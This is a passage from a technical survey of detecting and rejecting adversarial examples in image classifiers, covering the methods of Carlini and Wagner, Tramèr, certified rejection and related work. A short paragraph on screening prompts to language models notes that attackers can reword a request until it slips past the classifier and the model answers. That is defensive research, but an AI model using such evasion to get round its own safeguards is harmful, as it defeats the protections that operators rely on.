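The results were less convincing on other datasets. On a dataset of Android apps, where the task is to recognise malware, the outlier class gave almost no protection against the fast gradient sign method. The saliency-map attack still succeeded, but had to change 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. On a small medical dataset, the fast gradient sign method still fooled a logistic regression with an outlier class 87.2% of the time at the largest perturbation, compared with 0.7% for a neural network. Grosse and colleagues attribute the difference to the logistic regression's limited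 capacity.

Transfer also depended heavily on the training attack here. A digit classifier trained on saliency-map examples detected 77% to 99.6% of fast-gradient examples, depending on the size of the perturbation, while one trained on fast-gradient examples detected 9.6% of saliency-map examples.

### Testing a batch instead of a single input

Grosse and colleagues also tried a statistical test, which needs no detector network but does need a batch of inputs. It asks whether the batch could have come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean inputs. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

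$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(z,z')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,z)\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the clean distribution, $z$ and $z'$ are independent draws from the distribution behind the batch, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. If the distributions match, inputs are as similar across the two sets as within each one, and the terms cancel. To judge whether an observed value is too large to be chance, the defender repeatedly resamples the pooled inputs into two sets and recomputes the statistic. The defender flags the batch if the observed value is above 95% of the resampled ones, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% per batch.

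Grosse and colleagues ran the test with a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. A batch of 50 digits altered by the fast gradient method was enough for it to detect the attack in all 200 trials. For the saliency-map attack, it needed 100 examples. It failed even with 500 inputs when the attack targeted a decision tree and changed about one pixel per image. The test was also less reliable when the batch included some clean inputs.

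Ordinary image degradation can cause a positive result, as well as an attack. Fast-gradient perturbations raised the MMD on MNIST from 0.105 to 0.603, but blurring clean digits raised it to 1.021, so a dirty camera lens could also cause a positive result.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, including all the ones above. They used a stronger attack than most of the original papers had. It searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong class. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, so they judged a defence partly by how much larger it forced the change to be.

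They considered three levels of attacker knowledge. The first attacker does not know that a detector exists. The second has all the detector's weights. The third knows the detector's design but must train a substitute on separate data and hope that the attack transfers. For the fully informed attacker, they built a loss for each defence that was low only when the classifier chose the wrong class and the detector labelled the input "clean". The table summarises the first two levels. "Change" means the average perturbation size compared with the same attack on an undefended network.

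| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier class, Grosse and colleagues | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Attack always succeeded, with 10% more change |
| Separate network, Gong and colleagues | Caught 98% on MNIST | Attack always succeeded, with slightly over 10% more change |
| Attached network, Metzen and colleagues | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Attack succeeded, with 34% more change |
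| Unusual weight on minor image components | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeded by leaving those components alone |
| Classifier that uses only the main image components | No separate result | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of hidden-layer features | Caught 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms | No separate attack needed |
| MMD test on a batch, Grosse and colleagues | Missed 100 attacked digits and 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images | No separate attack needed |
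| Low density of last-layer features | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeded on MNIST, with 86% more change |
| Unstable output when units switch off at random | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, with 80% more change on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | Corrected 80% of weaker examples | Attack succeeded, with no more change |

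Several detectors failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner tested Metzen and colleagues' detector, it caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught only 81% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's own method, with a false-alarm rate too high for practical use. On CIFAR-10, Grosse's and Gong's detectors had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks.

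The component-based detector on MNIST picked up a real difference between clean and adversarial images, but one specific to that dataset. Principal components are directions in image space, ranked from most to least by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial digits had unusual weight on the last components, which corresponded mostly to pixels near the border. These pixels are almost always black in MNIST, and the attack had made them slightly grey. CIFAR-10 has no such border, and the difference disappeared there.

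Hiding the detector's weights gave little protection. Metzen and colleagues had pointed out that users normally see a classifier's output but not the detector's, so full access is a strong assumption. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the detector on separate halves of the data and attacked the first. The resulting examples fooled the second copy 84% of the time, and 98% with a larger perturbation.

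The strongest defence switched off units at random and checked whether the output stayed stable. The detector still caught 60% of the examples from the first tailored attack, so anyone who stopped there would have reported it as robust. A second attack, with a loss function that required fooling many random versions of the network together, succeeded 98% of the time.

The result has limits, because a defence that forces larger changes still makes the attack harder. On MNIST, the two best defences forced perturbations almost large enough for people to notice, and some of those attacks would presumably have failed under a strict limit on perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations stayed invisible even after a fivefold increase. Carlini and Wagner also describe training the attached detector on a fixed adversarial set, so their attack does not directly test the version that Metzen and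 colleagues hardened against attacks on the detector itself.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" recommends that future papers use the strongest known attacks, show that the defence withstands an attack designed against it, test on more than MNIST, and publish the code. It also recommends reporting detection and false-alarm rates separately, including at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Accuracy alone hides the trade-off between the two rates, since a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a clean input, or useless if it flags half of them.

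### The batch test, revised

Carlini and Wagner took the failure of the MMD test as a sign that statistical tests would not work without major changes. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) made such changes in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They reran the original test on CIFAR-10, confirmed that it failed, and traced the failure to three problems.

The Gaussian kernel compared images pixel by pixel, so it mostly picked up differences unrelated to the attack. Gao and colleagues' kernel also compares features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, where clean and adversarial images differ much more. Nobody had tuned the earlier kernel for detection, so they use part of the incoming batch to choose the new kernel's parameters, maximising the MMD relative to its sampling noise. They also replace the usual resampling procedure, which assumes independent inputs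 and can give too many false alarms when an attacker makes several adversarial images from one photograph. They use the wild bootstrap instead, which allows for dependence.

The revised test detected attacks in batches of 500 images more often than the six existing tests it was compared with. Clean and adversarial images therefore do come from measurably different distributions under the attacks tested, and the earlier test lacked the statistical power to detect the difference.

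Gao and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack in two versions. The first used PGD only to lower the test statistic, and the second also used it to raise the classifier's loss. The test still detected the images, and fewer of them fooled the classifier (89% with the first version and 61% with the second, compared with 100% for ordinary adversarial examples). However, the attacker worked against a kernel with fixed parameters, while the defender could retune the kernel on the attacked batch. This gives the defender an advantage if they can wait for enough inputs, though an attacker could try to anticipate the retuning.

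*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), one of two recent methods that build on this test, uses a tuned MMD first to detect attacks and then to train a network that removes the perturbation. Inputs that pass the test go straight to the classifier and the rest go through the denoiser, so the system does not have to discard clean images that share a batch with attacks. The paper reports better clean and robust accuracy than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under adaptive white-box attacks.

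They also offer a theoretical reason why an informed attacker should struggle:

$$\text{error on adversarial inputs} \;\le\; \text{error on clean inputs} + d_1(\text{clean}, \text{adversarial})$$

The distance $d_1$ is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. To get past the detector, the attacker has to make this distance small, which means the attack can cause only a few extra classification errors.

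The inequality is correct under their assumptions, but the detector measures a kernel statistic on a finite batch rather than $d_1$, and that statistic can be small while $d_1$ is large. The bound is also uninformative if adversarial images never occur as clean ones, because $d_1$ then has its maximum value of 2 and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The result also assumes that an image's true class does not depend on how the image was produced. This assumption fails in the worked example with two Gaussian classes. With a budget of 0.04 per coordinate instead of 0.03, the attacker can move each class exactly onto the other. The inputs as a whole then have the same distribution as before, so no test without class labels can detect the attack, yet the sign rule's accuracy drops from 97.7% to 2.3%. The assumption is more reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks, which are much further apart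 than the two Gaussian classes.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tackle the batch size. In their measurements, an MMD test on classifier features caught 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in average features, while attacks often change how widely the features spread. Their first statistic therefore compares the spread of the two sets:

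$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),f(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),f(x'))\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the features of an image and ℓ is a Gaussian kernel. Since every image has similarity 1 with itself, $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images. A second statistic compares how each image's features change when random noise is added to the image, because adversarial images often lie near a decision boundary and react more strongly.

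Zhou and colleagues combined the two and detected essentially every batch of ten adversarial images at a perturbation budget of 4/255, at least 24.8% better than earlier tests. They report that the method also withstood an adaptive attack they designed. They acknowledge that harmless changes in the inputs can also trigger it, because it tests for any change in the distribution.

### Other detectors and how their makers tested them

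In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) kept the feature-density detector from the table but changed the classifier's training loss to make detection easier. The network first learns to give the true class zero probability and split the probability evenly among the wrong classes. Flipping the sign of its scores then turns it into a normal classifier. This training makes the wrong classes equally likely on clean images and concentrates the features of those images in a small region. An attack towards one wrong class tends to move an image's features out of that region. The researchers also tested attackers with full knowledge of the defence, and report that these attackers had to add noise that a person would notice.

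A detector can also use only the classifier's outputs. *Are Odds Really Odd?*, a 2019 paper on bypassing statistical detection, trains a small network on the class scores of an image with and without added noise. In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) use only the scores of the image without added noise. On CIFAR-10, their detector was 73% to 99% accurate against single attacks and 79% to 96% accurate against mixtures of two. It did worst on the fast gradient sign method, possibly because they had tuned that attack to succeed only half the time, which leaves many "adversarial" images with fairly normal scores. They did not test any attack that targets the detector. An attacker with the classifier's weights can shape the class scores directly, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the detector would be against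 an informed attacker.

A newer approach uses diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. These models learn what clean images look like without reference to any classifier or attack, so a detector built on one should transfer better. But Zhou and colleagues note that an existing detector of this type is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

A classifier that detects adversarial examples can itself be attacked. Detectors of AI-generated pictures have the same weakness, although they separate real pictures from generated ones rather than clean inputs from adversarial ones. Some of these detectors check how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three detectors of this kind on images from four generators. All were reliable on unaltered images, but a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255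 reduced their accuracy to nearly 0%.

### When attacks are rare

Detection studies usually test on balanced sets. In real use, attacks may be very rare, and then even a low false-alarm rate can swamp the true alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them.
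- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attacks, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a balanced test set, the same detector would be 97% accurate and 99% of its alarms would be real. In the case where attacks are rare, even catching all of them would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. To make half the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one clean input in 10,500.

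Existing detectors are often far from that. Carlini and Wagner measured 81% detection and 28% false alarms for the attached detector, and at those rates about one alarm in 3,500 would be real. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of attacks on particle-physics classifiers, trained a detector on simulated events and tested it on real collision data. Even at high decision thresholds, the detector passed only about 80% of the clean events.

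Batch tests also have this problem. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a million inputs in batches of 100 would produce around 500 false alarms. If the 100 attacks were scattered at random, most affected batches would contain just one attack, or 1% of the inputs, whereas Zhou and colleagues did not test batches that were less than 20% adversarial. Batch tests are better suited to detecting attacks that arrive in a burst.

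How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after an alarm. A 1% false alarm rate may be acceptable if the system just runs a slower, more careful check, but not if it stops a car. The attacker also partly controls what share of inputs are attacks, and may send thousands of variants in search of one that works. This raises the share, so each alarm is more likely to be correct.

### Hostile prompts

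Language-model services can also use classifiers to screen prompts, but there the label describes intent or content, such as a request for help with a crime or an attempt to override the operator's instructions, and people can disagree about that. The label cannot record how someone altered the prompt, because a prompt usually has no clean original and no perturbation budget. There is also no equivalent of robust accuracy at 8/255, because an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as it still makes the same request. The base-rate calculation still applies, and the classifier still needs adaptive tests, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until it both passes the classifier and gets an answer from the model.

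## Is rejecting an adversarial input easier than classifying it correctly?

Rejecting an altered image looks easier than classifying it correctly, because a network can reject an altered picture of a cat by detecting that something is wrong, without identifying the cat. Rejection can also be safer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, where declining to predict is often much safer than acting on a wrong prediction. The hope that detection is easier motivated many of the defences that Carlini and Wagner broke.

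Comparing the two tasks requires a common measure. Let $g$ be a classifier that can return either a class or ⊥, meaning "rejected". It succeeds on an image $x$ of class $y$ at budget ε if

$$g(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad g(x+\delta)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

So the attacker wins only if the classifier outputs a wrong class. The first condition requires a correct answer on the clean image, since otherwise a classifier that rejects everything would score perfectly. Tramèr (2021) uses this definition in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* to prove that, if computing time is unlimited, the option to reject increases the perturbation budget a classifier can withstand by at most a factor of two.

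### The proof with two overlapping balls

Suppose $g$ succeeds on $x$ at budget ε, and picture a ball of radius ε around $x$. Everywhere inside it, $g$ either gives the right class or rejects. Tramèr uses $g$ to build a second classifier, $h$, which always names a class:

1. Run $g$ on the input. If $g$ names a class, output that class.
2. If $g$ rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 of it for another input that $g$ accepts, and output the class of that one.
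3. If there is no such input, guess.

Let an attacker move $x$ by at most ε/2, to $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 covers the ball of radius ε/2 around $\hat{x}$. This ball lies inside the ball of radius ε around $x$, because two moves of ε/2 add up to at most ε, so $g$ never assigns a wrong class in it. The smaller ball also contains $x$, which $g$ accepts, so it always contains at least one accepted input. $g$ therefore assigns the correct class to whichever accepted input the search returns. It follows that $h$ is correct at budget ε/2 on every image where $g$ succeeds at budget ε, and that the clean accuracy of $h$ is at least as high as that of $g$.

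Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. A classifier $h$ that is robust at ε/2 can be made robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to ε and still gets a wrong class accepted. Then $h$ must give that wrong class throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around the attacked input, including at the point halfway back to $x$. But that point is within ε/2 of $x$, where $h$ is correct, which is a contradiction. The construction also rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy equals the robust accuracy of $h$ at ε/2.

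The earlier example with two Gaussian classes shows both the benefit and the drawback of rejection. The sum $s$ has mean +2 or −2 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can shift it by up to 3. The rule rejects inputs with $|s|$ below a threshold and classifies the rest by the sign of $s$.

| Rejects inputs with | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Succeeds at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
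| (never rejects) | 97.7% | 0% | 15.9% |
| $\lvert s\rvert$ < 1 | 84.1% | 15.7% | 50.0% |
| $\lvert s\rvert$ < 1.5 | 69.1% | 30.8% | 69.1% |

Without rejection, the sign rule would also score 69.1% if the attacker could shift $s$ by only 1.5, half the full budget. Rejection helps here, but it lowers clean accuracy by 29 points. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that two-class problems have this kind of trade-off however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

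On real images the gain may be smaller. One robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr measured scored 85% at a budget of 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. Adding the reject option as just described would therefore raise its score at 4/255 to 85%, if someone could carry out the search.

### What "inefficient" leaves open

The search in step 2 is the difficult part because, for a deep network, finding an accepted input within a given distance is a non-convex optimisation problem that no practical method is guaranteed to solve. A gradient search might often succeed, since it needs to find only one accepted input, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

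A robust detector might therefore exist even though no usable robust classifier does. Tramèr accepts this but doubts that many detectors are robust for this reason. The construction needs no new training data, and it uses its unlimited computation only after training, when it classifies an input. Researchers do not know how to use that kind of computation to improve robustness. A lack of data seems to be the main obstacle. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. For some Gaussian problems, robust classification provably needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available.

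The theorem also does not rule out an efficient detector for some artificial problems, based on cryptography, where a robust classifier exists but is too hard to compute. Nor does it cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may change a small area of the image by any amount. This is because the proof adds two distances together, and the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance.

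### Using the theorem to check detection claims

The theorem gives a quick way to test any new detector by comparing its reported robust accuracy at budget ε with that of the best robust classifier at ε/2. If the detector's figure is much higher, its makers have either made a breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

Detection papers usually report error rates separately, so Tramèr combines them into a cautious lower bound:

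$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{false alarms} - \text{missed attacks} - \text{clean error}$$

One CIFAR-10 detector had up to 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% clean error at an ℓ2 budget of 4.0. Those rates imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at half that budget, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10%. On handwritten digits, the detector's paper allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can usually replace the image with a different digit, which no detector could reasonably reject.

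Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than the state of the art. Some exceeded it by only a few points, but a 2019 detector implied 75% robust accuracy where the best classifier had 30%. The main reason is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and reported the results as if they held for every attack.

As robust classifiers improve, a detector claim that looked absurd in 2021 might pass this comparison now, but some still fail. The figures for an ImageNet detector from 2017 imply a classifier with 76% robust accuracy at 5/255, while AdvXL, which was trained on over a billion images, reaches 71.0% at the easier budget of 4/255.

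Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector works, since one with modest claimed robustness can still be broken. Tramèr's argument is about where the burden of proof lies.

### Training the classifier to reject

Most of the detectors in Tramèr's survey work alongside an already trained classifier. The alternative is to train the classifier itself to reject inputs, as Grosse and colleagues did with their outlier class. *Playing it Safe* (2019) used this approach in adversarial training and evaluated it with attacks designed to cause misclassification and avoid rejection at the same time.

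A simple reject class has an awkward training target, because the correct answer jumps from "cat" to "reject" between two nearly identical images. Hosseini and colleagues (2017) made the change gradual by adding a NULL label whose target probability grows with the size of the perturbation, so the target for a cat image shifts from mostly "cat" to mostly NULL as the image is altered more. They were defending against black-box attacks that reuse adversarial examples made against another network.

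Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, have a similar gradual target but no extra output. The network expresses doubt by spreading its probability evenly over the ordinary classes, and the system rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. For a perturbation δ, the training target is

$$\lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

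Here onehot($y$) puts all the probability on the true class. λ falls from 1 with no perturbation, where the target is the ordinary label, to 0 at the full budget, where the target is uniform. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so the target approaches uniform very quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target probability of the true class is 41% at a tenth of the budget and about 10%, or almost uniform, at half the budget.

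The attack used in training has to change too. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the true class, and against this network it could do this by making the output uniform, which leads to rejection. Stutz and colleagues instead maximise the highest probability given to any wrong class. Half of each batch is clean, so training still rewards confident predictions on ordinary images.

An example with two points exactly ε apart, one in each class, shows the benefit of confidence-calibrated training. The attacker can move either point onto the other, so standard adversarial training gives the classifier both labels at the same place, and the best it can do is misclassify the rarer point. Confidence-calibrated training instead uses one label plus some uncertainty, so the classifier can predict the clean label at both points, and clean error falls to zero. This result concerns only clean accuracy,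 because an attacker can still turn one point into the other, and by Tramèr's definition no classifier can succeed on both.

### How well confidence-calibrated training worked

Stutz and colleagues chose the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, and they gave the competing networks the same option to reject. The table shows error rates for accepted inputs on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training is the hybrid kind, in which half of each batch is clean. Both robust networks were trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03, or about 8/255.

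| Test | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, budget 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| At most 10 changed pixels | 74.4% | 23.0% |

Rejection did not help against the attack used in training. The advantages were higher clean accuracy and better robustness to other kinds of attack. Adversarial training teaches the network to be confident within a particular region around each image, but doesn't specify how it should behave outside that region. A network that has learned to become less confident as inputs move away from the data may continue to do so under other kinds of change. When random noise was modified by an attack designed to raise confidence, the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of the resulting inputs and the calibrated network accepted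 none.

Excluding attacked images does not artificially lower these robust error rates, because nearly every test image still counts in the denominator. An image counts if any version of it within the budget passes the threshold, and the unaltered image is one of those versions.

The ℓ2 result also roughly passes Tramèr's test. It corresponds to about 48% robust accuracy with rejection at a budget of 2, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a budget of 1. That is believable, because the classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 66% at a budget of 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

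The measured error of a network that can reject inputs depends heavily on how thoroughly it is attacked. On photographs of house numbers, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts and kept the most damaging result for each image. The best single run produced 23.6% error on the calibrated network, 15.5 points below the 39.1% from all the runs together. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Networks that assign low confidence to adversarial inputs are harder to attack by gradient, so a single run greatly overstates their robustness.

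### None-of-the-above classes

Some defences train the reject class without adversarial examples. Roos (2020) observes in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* that an ordinary classifier must assign every possible image to one of its classes, so a digit classifier must label even white noise as a digit. The regions for two digits therefore touch, and the border between them may run close to real examples.

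Roos added an eleventh output, for a null class, to an MNIST classifier and made half of its training inputs null images. These were random noise, digits cut into tiles and shuffled, or averages of two different digits. The averages are meant to make the network assign the region between classes to the null class. Clean accuracy stayed near 99%, and the best networks put nearly all adversarial images in the null class. But those images were made with the single-step fast gradient sign method, and one of the tests used images made against a network that had not learned to use the null class.

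Standard attacks are badly suited to this kind of defence. An attack that raises the loss on the true class can stop at "none of the above", because that answer is also wrong as far as the loss is concerned. The defender then counts a success. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$ and $z_\bot$ for the reject score, an adapted attack could instead maximise

$$\max_{k\ne y,\;k\le K} z_k(x+\delta) \;-\; \max\big(z_y(x+\delta),\,z_\bot(x+\delta)\big)$$

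This is positive only when a wrong ordinary class beats both the true class and the reject class.

Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, studied why existing attacks fail against none-of-the-above classes. They adapted and released eight of those attacks, seven for images and one for text, and concluded that adding such a class does not by itself solve the problem.

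PadNet, another 2026 paper, reports that its barrier class does withstand adaptive attacks. Three of the four people who developed the adapted attacks also wrote PadNet. PadNet is meant to thicken the boundaries between ordinary classes, much as Roos's averaged digits do. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) gives some independent support for this aim. It measures thickness as the distance needed to cross the boundary along a straight line between two classes, and finds that five common ways of improving robustness all make the boundary thicker.

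The two papers can both be right, since Jatho and colleagues reject the claim that the extra class is enough *alone*, and a barrier in the right place might add something. But Jatho and colleagues have the stronger evidence. They set out to break a family of defences, and an attack that works is conclusive for the network it fools. PadNet's result is that attacks failed to break one defence. A better attack could overturn it, and the house-number experiment shows how much damage a few dozen extra attempts can reveal.

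### Certified rejection

A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that no attack within the budget can succeed. The most common method for training one is interval bound propagation. Start with the range of values each pixel can take, from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$. Then work out, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each unit's value. If a layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds $b$, and the input ranges have centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, the output ranges have

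$$\text{centres } Wc+b \quad\text{and half-widths } |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ replaces every weight by its absolute value. The standard activation function, which sets negative values to zero, is applied to both ends of each range. If the lowest possible score of the true class in the last layer is still above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is certified.

The ranges are safe but loose, and they get looser with every layer, because the method treats units as independent. If two units always rise and fall together, for example, their difference never changes, but the method still gives it a wide range.

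Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, add a reject class $a$ to this scheme. They certify an image if, for every wrong class $k$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \max\big(z_y - z_k,\; z_a - z_k\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

with all scores computed at $x+\delta$. At each point in the ball, either the true class or the reject class must score at least as high as $k$. It may be the true class at one point and the reject class at another, so the network doesn't have to commit to a single response for the whole ball.

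The training loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first is the usual worst-case loss on the true class, and the last is the ordinary loss on clean images. The middle one is new. For each image it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \min\big(L(x+\delta,\,y),\; L(x+\delta,\,a)\big)$$

so the network is judged on whichever acceptable answer it is closer to giving. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, and training instead lowers an upper bound on it that comes from the intervals.

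### Several reject classes

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, argue that one reject class may be too few. In their example, clean data lie around 0 on a line and attacked data around −10 and +10. A linear classifier with one reject class can cut the line only once, so it has to miss one of the two attacked groups and misclassifies about a third of all inputs. With two reject classes, it can cut at −5 and +5, and the error falls below 1%.

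Keeping the reject classes as separate outputs is better for certification than combining them in an extra layer. With that layer, a deeper network could draw both cuts using one reject class, but every extra layer loosens the intervals.

The extra classes tend to collapse into copies of each other, which Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy. In the example, training can get stuck with both cuts near +5, where moving either one slightly brings no improvement. In a small CIFAR-10 network, four reject classes worked better than one, but ten worked worse than one.

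Their remedy is a penalty based on weights that the certification already computes. To certify an image, the method assigns weights to the true class and each reject class, adding up to 1, and looks for the weights that give the strongest guarantee. An unused reject class has a weight near zero. The penalty applies when a class's average weight over a batch falls below a minimum, which pushes training to use all the classes. With the penalty, results were nearly the same for any number of reject classes from 4 to 20.

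The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Baharlouei and colleagues report for their deep network and for earlier methods. A clean image that the network rejects counts as an error in the clean columns.

| Method | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, no reject class | 49.5% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| IBP-CROWN (tighter bounds), no reject class | 46.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
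| One reject class, Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 44.4% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several reject classes, Baharlouei and colleagues | 43.3% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| The same network with a more exact final check | 43.3% | 42.5% | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Rejection helps most at the larger budget. Using several reject classes instead of one adds about two to three points. Nearly two-thirds of the last row's large lead over the single reject class at 8/255 comes from the more exact check, which was not used on the single-class network.

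At 16/255, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy. This should be impossible, but the two measures treat rejected clean images differently. A clean image that the network rejects counts as an error in clean accuracy, but it still meets the certification condition, which accepts rejection everywhere in the ball, including at the centre. Such an image would fail under Tramèr's definition, so the certified figures for networks with reject classes are somewhat inflated.

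Tramèr also compared certified classifiers with certified rejection and found almost exactly the factor of two. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues' rejection network had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Certified rejection is attractive in practice because it achieves this robustness efficiently, without the search that the theorem needs.

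All of these networks give up a lot of clean accuracy to get their guarantees. A mid-sized network with ordinary adversarial training has about 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly twice theirs, and about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A better attack could lower that 50%, but not the certified figures.

### When the attacker wants a rejection

All the definitions so far count rejecting a perturbed image as a success, however small the perturbation. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* points out that this is the usual convention in the research. The convention suits a phone that asks for a passcode when it doesn't recognise a face, but it suits a car that brakes at every sign it rejects much less well, because an attacker may want the car to brake. An attacker might also want a moderation system to send thousands of harmless posts to its human reviewers, so that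 they have no time for the harmful ones.

The reject option is a weakness against such an attacker. In the Gaussian example, the rule that rejects inputs with $|s|$ below 1.5 scored best under Tramèr's definition. But an attacker who can shift $s$ by 3 can make it reject 99.4% of inputs, whereas a rule that never rejects isn't vulnerable to this attack.

If a rejection is as bad as an error, a reject class cannot help, because replacing each rejection with a guess would never lower the score and would sometimes raise it. The value of rejecting therefore depends on how much less bad it is than an error. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $c$, and the attacker maximizes the defender's loss. The attacker can force the rule above into an error on 30.9% of inputs and into a rejection on another 68.5%, for an average loss of $0.309 + 0.685c$. The sign rule, which never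 rejects, has an average loss of 0.841, so rejecting is better if $c$ is below about 0.78. But always answering "plus" has an average loss of only 0.5, and rejecting is better than that only if $c$ is below 0.28.

A designer could penalize rejections during training, with the largest penalty for images that are almost unaltered. Confidence-calibrated training instead encourages rejection even for moderate perturbations, since its target is close to uniform at only half the perturbation budget. This makes attacks easy to reject, but it also lets an attacker easily get an image rejected.

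## Does removing the clean-or-adversarial difference from the features make a network robust?

Detectors and reject classes use the difference between clean and adversarial images. Other methods try to remove that difference from the network's features during training, so that later layers process an adversarial image of a cat the same way as a clean one. The domain label is needed only during training, to measure how much of the difference is left, so the finished network is an ordinary classifier with $K$ outputs.

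### The bound behind the idea

The idea comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that learn from one kind of data (the source domain) and then have to work on another (the target domain). For example, a classifier might learn from labelled photographs and then have to recognise drawings that nobody has labelled. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, treat clean images as the source and adversarial images as the target. They then apply a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For any classifier $h$ in a given family,

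$$\text{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

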